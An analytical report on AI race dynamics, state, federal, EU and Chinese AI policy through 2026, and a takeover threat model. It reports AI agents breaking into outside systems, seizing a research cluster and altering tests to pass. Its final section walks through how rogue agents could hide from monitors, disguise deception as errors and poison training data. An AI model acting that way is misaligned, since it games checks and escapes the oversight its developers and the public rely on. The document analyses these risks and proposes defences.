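Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. Today's models can, and he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. But in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

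### Could one company simply stop?

Critics respond that a company that fears its own product can stop making it. Anthropic conceded in its June proposal that a pause by one company was "achievable immediately", but said that it would accomplish much less than a joint one, because "it would change who the front-runner is".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it deplores and is preparing to sell shares. A leading company has an interest in believing that its lead makes everyone safer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to achieve the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside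 audits.

Nathan Calvin, another critic, compiled a list of Anthropic's recent actions that seemed to contradict its warnings. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending to speed up AI research, and the weaker policy of February. Amodei replied that the business decisions on the list were ordinary and predated the call for pacing, and that Anthropic needed flexibility in its policy. He admitted that the company had handled some other matters badly. In Anthropic's defense, he said it had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and blocked so many biological questions that it lost business.

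Amodei's list is evidence against the charge that Anthropic never gives anything up for safety, and against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. Anthropic delayed a powerful model, OpenAI interrupted its own model training, and both stayed among the leaders. A company can apparently slow down somewhat on its own, but nobody knows how much, and neither example shows that it could stop for a year.

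Amodei's own strategy makes the question harder to avoid. He wants a "race to the top", in which a responsible company attracts better staff and customers and its rivals copy it. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four outside organizations, including METR, about a month after Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators. The White House had also recommended such steps, so Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. But if a company's good conduct can influence its rivals, its restraint might too. Amodei could reply that rivals will copy a small sacrifice more readily than a large one, and that a company has more influence while it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

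### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Researchers use simple mathematical models to study race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and take more risk because rivals might get ahead. The bleakest result comes from a paper that the economist David Tan first circulated in December 2025. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) models two players who could each deploy an extremely powerful AI. Whoever deploys first gets the prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it is not.

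Here is an example with invented numbers. Deployment costs $10 billion, the prize is worth $100 billion, and there is an 80% chance that the AI is safe. A disaster would cost each company $1 trillion. Company A's expected results, in billions of dollars, are:

Deploy first: (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 1,000) − 10 = −130

Let the rival deploy first: −(0.2 × 1,000) = −200

Both results are terrible, but deploying first is better by $70 billion. The rival makes the same calculation, so both rush to deploy something they expect to lose money on. Tan calls this range of situations the "suicide region".

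A would still go first even if the disaster were ten times worse. A suffers the same expected loss whichever company causes the disaster, so this loss cancels out when A compares its two options. Only the prize and the cost of deployment remain, and going first is still worth $70 billion more to A.

A worse disaster enlarges the suicide region, the range of prizes for which A would race at an expected loss. In the example, A wants to beat its rival whenever the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. With a $1 trillion disaster, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds $262.5 billion. With a $10 trillion disaster, that threshold rises to about $2.5 trillion.

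The result gets worse if A thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose A believes that the rival's AI has a 30% chance of causing the disaster, compared with 20% for its own. Letting the rival go first now costs A $300 billion on average, so the advantage of deploying first rises to $170 billion. The more A fears the disaster, the stronger its incentive to deploy first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and thinks it applies to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Two rival companies can both have this incentive, even though at most one of them can be the more careful one.

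Tan also concludes that warning shots will fail to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This follows if a warning shot only persuades people that a disaster would be larger. But it might also persuade them that their AI is less likely to work as intended, which would make winning less valuable. If A's estimate of the chance that the AI is safe falls from 80% to 50%, the advantage of deploying first falls from $70 billion to $40 billion. The advantage disappears only when that estimate falls to 10%, so people would have to change their minds a great deal to lose the incentive to deploy first.

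### What if restraint lowers the risk?

Tan's result depends on assuming that if A waits, the rival still deploys the same AI at the same moment with the same 20% risk of disaster. But the rival might slow down once nobody is chasing it, and use the time for safety work. The table shows what happens if A's waiting reduces the risk to 10%.

| Company A's expected result, in billions of dollars | Disaster costs $1 trillion | Disaster costs $10 trillion |
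|---|---|---|
| A deploys first | −130 | −1,930 |
| Rival deploys first, risk still 20% | −200 | −2,000 |
| Rival deploys first, risk falls to 10% | −100 | −1,000 |

In the last row, A does better by holding back, and the size of the disaster matters again. A's restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 7 percentage points for the smaller disaster, or by more than 0.7 points for the larger one. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone should therefore be willing to give up the lead for a very small reduction in risk, provided they believe their restraint would cause it.

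The companies and their critics disagree mainly about this effect. Anthropic fears that its absence would raise the total risk, because less careful developers would lead, while the critics think it would lower the risk. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an older model that helps explain why either could be right. Each team chooses how cautious to be, and caution slows it down. The team with the most capability left after subtracting what it loses to caution wins, and a less cautious winner is more likely to cause a disaster.

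Suppose complete caution costs one unit of capability, every team knows how far ahead the others are, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. The trailing teams will drop all caution to catch up. The leader can then afford only as much caution as it has lead. If teams A, B and C have 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 units of capability, A leads by 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. The effect of stopping depends on which team stops:

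- If A stops, B leads C by only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%.
- If B stops, A leads C by 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

The argument that stopping only changes who leads is incomplete, because stopping also changes how close the race is. In this example, the risk rises if the leader stops and falls if the runner-up does. If the gap between B and C were larger, even the leader stopping would reduce the risk. For instance, if C had only 0.2 units, B would lead by 0.5 after A stopped, and the risk would fall to 50%.

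The risk also depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. If each team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, A can be twice as cautious in the original race, and the risk falls from 70% to 40%. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. This is a problem for proposals to make AI development more transparent, but the finding concerns information about who is ahead. Evidence that a rival is keeping its safety promises could make teams less reckless.

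Both models leave out a danger that the summer's incidents made obvious, which is that a company doesn't have to win the race to cause an accident. If two companies each have an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

If one company stops and the other changes nothing, the risk falls to 20%. Four developers reported that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, so companies create at least some of the risk separately. But the risks are not fully independent, because the companies use similar methods, and if one stopped, a rival might hire its staff and buy its computing power.

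Tan's premise that the winner takes everything is also doubtful for today's AI industry, in which several companies sell products of similar quality and overtake one another every few months. However, he is describing a future AI that would give its owner lasting dominance. As evidence that developers already trade safety for speed, he mentions that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far smarter than people. This is weak evidence, since the team's two leaders had just resigned and competition may not have been the only reason for disbanding it.

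### When an agreement would hold

In Tan's example, both companies get zero if neither deploys, while a company that deploys alone expects to lose $130 billion. A company that was certain its rival would wait would therefore wait too. The companies race only because neither can be certain the other will wait, which is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators and for the verification tools that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want.

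But this works only if both companies take the danger seriously enough. If one of them thinks a disaster would cost it $100 billion, it expects to gain from deploying even when its rival holds back:

(0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) − 10 = +50

That company would break the agreement if it could, so verification would need to be backed by penalties. Tan notes a similar result in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), where mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He objects that their model describes players who have not yet started racing. He would rather change the payoffs, by making developers liable for harm or by making the winner share the prize. In the example, giving the loser about 44% of the prize removes any reason to give anything up to be first. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan thinks the threat of liability could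 still deter careless developers, because they can't know in advance how bad a failure would be.

People do not behave exactly like players in these models, and simulation games are one way to see what they might do. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilizing and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players repeatedly made international agreements, which Tan's model does not allow for, but they had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

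The findings are suggestive, but they are facilitators' observations, not results from a controlled experiment. The game's designers decided how dangerous AI would be and how much cooperation would help, so the findings can't confirm those assumptions. They are better evidence that intelligent people who understand the danger of a race can still end up in one.

### A limit that companies could measure

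On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal resembles the old if-then commitments, except that it would bind competing companies to the same limits.

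Such an agreement needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, its perplexity over those two words is

(1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/2) = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. Companies can calculate it with little compute and without human graders.

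Anthropic replied within four days with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning, which can make them better at carrying out tasks without making them better at predicting text. More of this training could make the agreement counterproductive, because such training had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating.

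## How governments answered warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

By the time OpenAI and Anthropic asked for limits that would also bind their rivals, governments had been hearing warnings about advanced AI for more than three years. They responded with summits, testing institutes, laws, executive orders and many bills. These measures range from declarations that require almost nothing of the countries that sign them to orders to take a model off the market, which can cost a company a lot of money.

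### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

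Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it proposed no policy for governments to adopt.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share its safety test results. In November Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models, and the summit commissioned the scientific review that became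 the *International AI Safety Report*.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they had set. This voluntary promise was the strongest made at any of the summits.

Governments then put less emphasis on safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it largely to promote investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, although both institutes kept testing models. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order on his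 first day back in office. The order was the first American attempt to make companies report on their most powerful models, and it lasted less than 15 months.

### What the American states require

California came close to enacting a much stricter law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm. The state could have sued developers that did not comply.

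Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on firmer evidence, but said California should not wait for a catastrophe. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

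Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, protect employees who report dangers, and tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an outside audit or give California the power to stop a model.

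The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on the deception rule, and a company's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that rule.

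New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the bill close to California's law. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an office to oversee them, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed an AI law in 2026.

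In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why Anthropic supported laws like these instead of stricter ones. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Transparency would produce the evidence for a better law later. By June he thought this evidence existed, and that the government should be able to block a frontier model the way aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

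By September, the legislators who wrote the state laws were less patient. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called the summer's break-ins "a warning shot to us all". The five signers, from New York, Illinois and California, asked AI companies to immediately negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outsiders to verify it. They did not want this to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and they thought coordinated efforts to control the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their request was a frank admission that their own laws, which they described as the country's three strongest on AI safety, were not enough.

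### Europe's law and its delays

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any American law. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most powerful models in Europe have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. From August 2026, the European Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and demand that it restrict or withdraw a model.

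The delays concern a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The rules matter a lot to people wrongly refused a loan by a computer, but they have little to do with losing control of a frontier model.

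The bigger gap for this danger is that the Act mainly covers models on the European market and largely exempts research and development before a model is placed there. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased research model, so the Act might not have applied to it.

### The June 2026 executive order

The Trump administration resisted binding rules but did react to one warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was extremely good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On June 2 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework for such models.

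The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order says that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence to develop or release AI.

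The NSA bases its decision on a model's hacking ability. The order does not direct anyone to test whether a model pursues aims of its own or behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching. A hacking test could still reveal misalignment by accident, as OpenAI's did.

Officials finished the framework in early August and refused to publish it. People familiar with the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it left out open models, which anyone can download and modify, and did not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model. According to The Next Web, the tests and the threshold are classified, but the framework itself is not. One official said that its being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The administration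 was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government has sound reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing a hacking test would help companies train for it and might give attackers ideas. But this doesn't explain why it should hide its procedures, including who decides and how a company can appeal. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had also told the federal testing centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the June order into effect.

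Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, gives the order some credit for creating the basic structure that a working oversight system would need, but criticizes it for leaving participation optional. A separate article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have made participation compulsory without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

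### Two models withdrawn in three days

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used an existing law to restrict two versions of a new model that Anthropic had released on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 12 the department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

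The department lifted the controls on June 30. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls.

This may have been a false alarm. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government has not published an analysis to compare it with. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested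 on the government's own assessment of the risk. He also said, according to S&P Global (2026), that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

Even if the danger was small, a pause of two and a half weeks was a sensible response to an uncertain warning because it was limited and reversible. The worse problem is that nobody outside the government can tell what would trigger another pause. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to individual companies.

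Other companies saw that they were expected to cooperate. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Altman said publicly that the company had not planned to do this. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary route. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary in name only, and warns that a president could use it to reward friends and punish critics. Conner (2026) makes a similar case in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, but he also wrote the think tank's analysis, so the two are not independent.

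If they are right, the United States has fairly strong power over frontier AI after all. But officials have used it only when a company releases a model. The government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet the same day, and over the following days some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The approval may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for its test and customers would not get that version. But a review before release could not have stopped an accident inside the company. The fictional OpenBrain uses the same gap in oversight to keep Agent-2 away from Britain's safety institute.

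### Bills in Congress

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

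*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition is much broader than California's and seems to cover the Hugging Face attack. A shutdown order would have come too late to stop that attack, which ended a week before OpenAI knew about it. The duty to keep a working off switch could matter more, because a company would have to build the switch before an emergency.

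By mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce another kill-switch bill, Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of these proposals had a date for a vote. Scribner (2026) listed several more in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* and noted that the country still had no mandatory national framework, which remained true at the start of December.

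Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, organizations could evaluate models without a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model that posed "unacceptable risks", with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. After what happened to Fable, Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved. But a government that must prove an imminent catastrophe is in the same position as Boisjoly the night before Challenger's launch, when he had reason for concern but no proof. METR could not confidently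 rule out serious misalignment at Anthropic, and under Anthropic's draft that kind of uncertainty would not be enough for a court to block a model.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. An earlier attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, though a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, describes the December order as the background to the June order. Technology companies fairly complain that 50 different sets of rules would be costly to follow. But state laws contain most of the binding American duties to disclose frontier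 AI risks, so if Congress overrides them without replacing those duties, the government will receive fewer warnings than it does now.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads AI talks with China, has given the administration's main reason for refusing to slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on September 8, as quoted by Axios. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". The summer's incidents do not seem to have changed his argument. In June, before the break-ins, he had already called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

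Some evidence supports Bessent. In mid-September China's Foreign Ministry also rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The United States could lose its lead if it paused alone for a long time. But that is a much weaker reason to reject a joint pause with verification, and no reason to reject requiring companies to report incidents or publish their safety tests, which would barely slow them down. Bessent's second claim also assumes that whoever is ahead will control the AI, but an American lead would be no protection if a misaligned system escaped from an American company.

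In October Bessent criticized "alarmism without solutions" from AI leaders and said that the labs had to take responsibility for the risks. When an interviewer pointed out that executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, also reports that Trump had called warnings of AI doom a hoax and rejected new federal rules. Bessent's advice to the companies is hard to reconcile with his view that the United States cannot slow down. If every leading American company followed it, the country would slow down. If only one did, its rivals would overtake it, and in "Pacing the Frontier" the companies had asked for the government's help for that reason.

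The administration has nevertheless been talking to China. On September 20 Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept American chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to the alert system at the White House that month, but that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November Bessent said the two governments also expected to compare how they test models before release and how they keep people in command of the technology. The talks include no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

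An alert system requires little of either side, like the notification treaty after Chernobyl, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese bank, for example, an alert could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government. But a government can only warn the other side about incidents it knows of. OpenAI did not recognize its own agents' attack for a week, and no general federal law required it to tell Washington.

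China's public position changed in November. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

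These steps still impose very few obligations. Since 2023 China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, but those rules are mostly about controlling content. The planning agency has said only that it intends to legislate, and the essay in the Party journal is not policy. The essay does make Bessent's claim less certain, because a government that lets its leading journal discuss human extinction might consider restraint if its rival offered the same. Neither government has publicly offered this, and Trump said in September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

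### Ignored, or waiting for better evidence?

The table shows where the main responses stood at the start of December 2026.

| Response | What it obliges anyone to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Nothing | Later summits put less emphasis on safety |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Report on the largest models and share test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
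| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, audits, reasonable care, ability to shut down | Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's frontier AI law (2025) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August |
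| June 2026 executive order | Nothing, for developers | Framework complete but unpublished |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Keep foreigners from using them without a licence | Lifted, but the government can restore them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep an off switch and obey shutdown orders | Not passed |
| US–China alert system | Nothing on the pace of development | Agreed in principle |

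One argument that governments ignored the warnings is that they often removed the strictest part of a measure. California dropped SB 1047's audits and its duty to take reasonable care, New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the federal government dropped Biden's reporting rule without replacing it. Five months after the summer's break-ins, no new federal law requires AI companies to do anything differently.

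The more generous reading is that governments set up ways to learn about the danger before they could know what to forbid. The testing institutes and incident reports fit this reading. So does Newsom, who vetoed a bill that he thought lacked evidence, asked experts to provide some, and signed a narrower law the following year. A strict law in 2023 might well have aimed at the wrong thing, since few legislators would have thought to prohibit what the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Delaying useful technology also deprives people of its benefits, even if nobody can identify who lost out.

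The US government's response doesn't fit either reading neatly. It issued an executive order less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it forced Fable off the market in three days. It can evidently act fast on a warning about AI when it already worries about the danger, such as foreign hackers getting a better weapon. But it apparently took no comparable step against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, although AI agents had actually broken into a company. Foreign misuse is a real threat, but it may also be one of Turner's decoys, drawing officials' attention away from what an AI system might do without any foreign involvement.

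A government that is sincerely waiting for evidence should collect it and say roughly what would change its mind. Europe and California at least require companies to give them some evidence. The US government has a threshold for AI models, but the threshold is secret and based on hacking ability. None of these governments has said publicly what sign of misalignment would lead it to halt a company's work, so outsiders can't tell whether a government is waiting or has decided not to act, just as nobody in 1998 could tell from the joint statement on derivatives that Rubin privately agreed with Born.

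It is also too early to conclude much from the lack of a federal law. Congress passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. Twenty-two months after the Hugging Face attack would be May 2028. Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right and Congress takes as long as it did after Lehman, it would be regulating a technology very different from the one involved in the attack.

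## How an ignored warning could end in global catastrophe

If Congress responds slowly to warnings about frontier AI and does not regulate it until 2028, the delay will matter only if something goes badly wrong in the meantime. It will lead to a global catastrophe only if the harm also spreads, nobody stops it, and people cannot recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each of these steps needs its own evidence. A break-in by AI agents does not show that AI could cause a worldwide disaster, and even a worldwide disaster would not show that humanity could never rebuild. It is especially hard to show that AI could cause extinction, because people live in so many places and conditions that some might survive almost anything. People could also permanently lose control without anyone dying, if they handed over so much authority to AI that they could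 no longer take it back.

AI might also differ from earlier technologies in how it fails. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A capable AI system with aims of its own might do both. This is the main reason ignoring a warning about AI could be worse than ignoring one about a reactor, though it applies only if AI systems develop such aims and people lose control of those systems. AI could also cause a catastrophe by helping someone who wants to cause one, or through many smaller harms that weaken a society's ability to cope.

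### From a hidden deployment to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published an account in August 2026 of how a similar incident could lead to an AI takeover. She wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", describing how close it came to a takeover, not the probability of one. Six months before the attack, a typical known case of AI cheating involved one agent altering a test so that it would pass. In the July attack, hundreds of agents worked together for days. Cotra thought another jump this large in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give agents a strong motive to maintain a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run on a company's computers without its knowledge or permission.

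She expected frontier agents to be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months, by late February 2027. The forecast covers only that ability. She called the rest of the sequence plausible but gave no date for it. Her post could be read as predicting a takeover within six months, and she expanded it two days later in response to questions. She also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies could prove the forecast wrong by dramatically improving their security.

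The sequence starts when agents launch other agents that no person has asked for. To do this, they need a motive and the necessary permissions. The motive could be ordinary. The July agents spent a lot of effort managing limited computing budgets, so a hidden group with no such limit would have been very useful for cheating on their test. Cotra thinks they lacked the permissions during the week she studied, though the agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster on July 19 might have had them. Those agents were so conspicuous that OpenAI quickly shut them down. A company can stop the sequence at this step by strictly controlling who can start new agents and keeping a complete list of what is running.

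Next, the deployment has to stay hidden, which requires agents that care whether people notice them and can mislead whatever people use to check on them. Records that agents cannot alter would help people detect the deployment, but people increasingly need AI to read those records. The outside investigators of the July attack had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to do so. Cotra noted that AI models make so many strange mistakes that a deliberately misleading answer might look like just another mistake. Patel suggested that independently built models could watch the frontier ones, since they would be less likely to join in. Cotra doubted that open models would be capable enough for this.

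The rogue agents then try to influence the company's new models, either by recruiting them once they are running or by tampering with their training data. Tampering would work only if it survived the rest of training and tests didn't detect it. Like their developers, the agents would also have to make a more capable model share their aims, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Even if they failed, people might not be safe, because the new model's aims could differ from both the agents' and the developers'. Careful control of training data, and audits by outsiders who can see how a company trains its models, could stop the agents at this point.

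Meanwhile the company hands more of its research and operations to AI. The rogue agents don't have to cause this, because companies are already doing it to move faster. The agents benefit if employees no longer understand the work well enough to notice that the agents are steering it. A company could require people to understand and approve the main decisions about training, but this would slow it down.

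Governments and armies also come to depend on AI. Cotra expects countries to feel they need AI strategists and AI-controlled drones to keep up with their rivals. The danger is greatest if many of these systems run on models from one company that has lost control of its training. To reduce this danger, a government could buy from several developers, keep weapons under separate control, and regularly practise working without AI.

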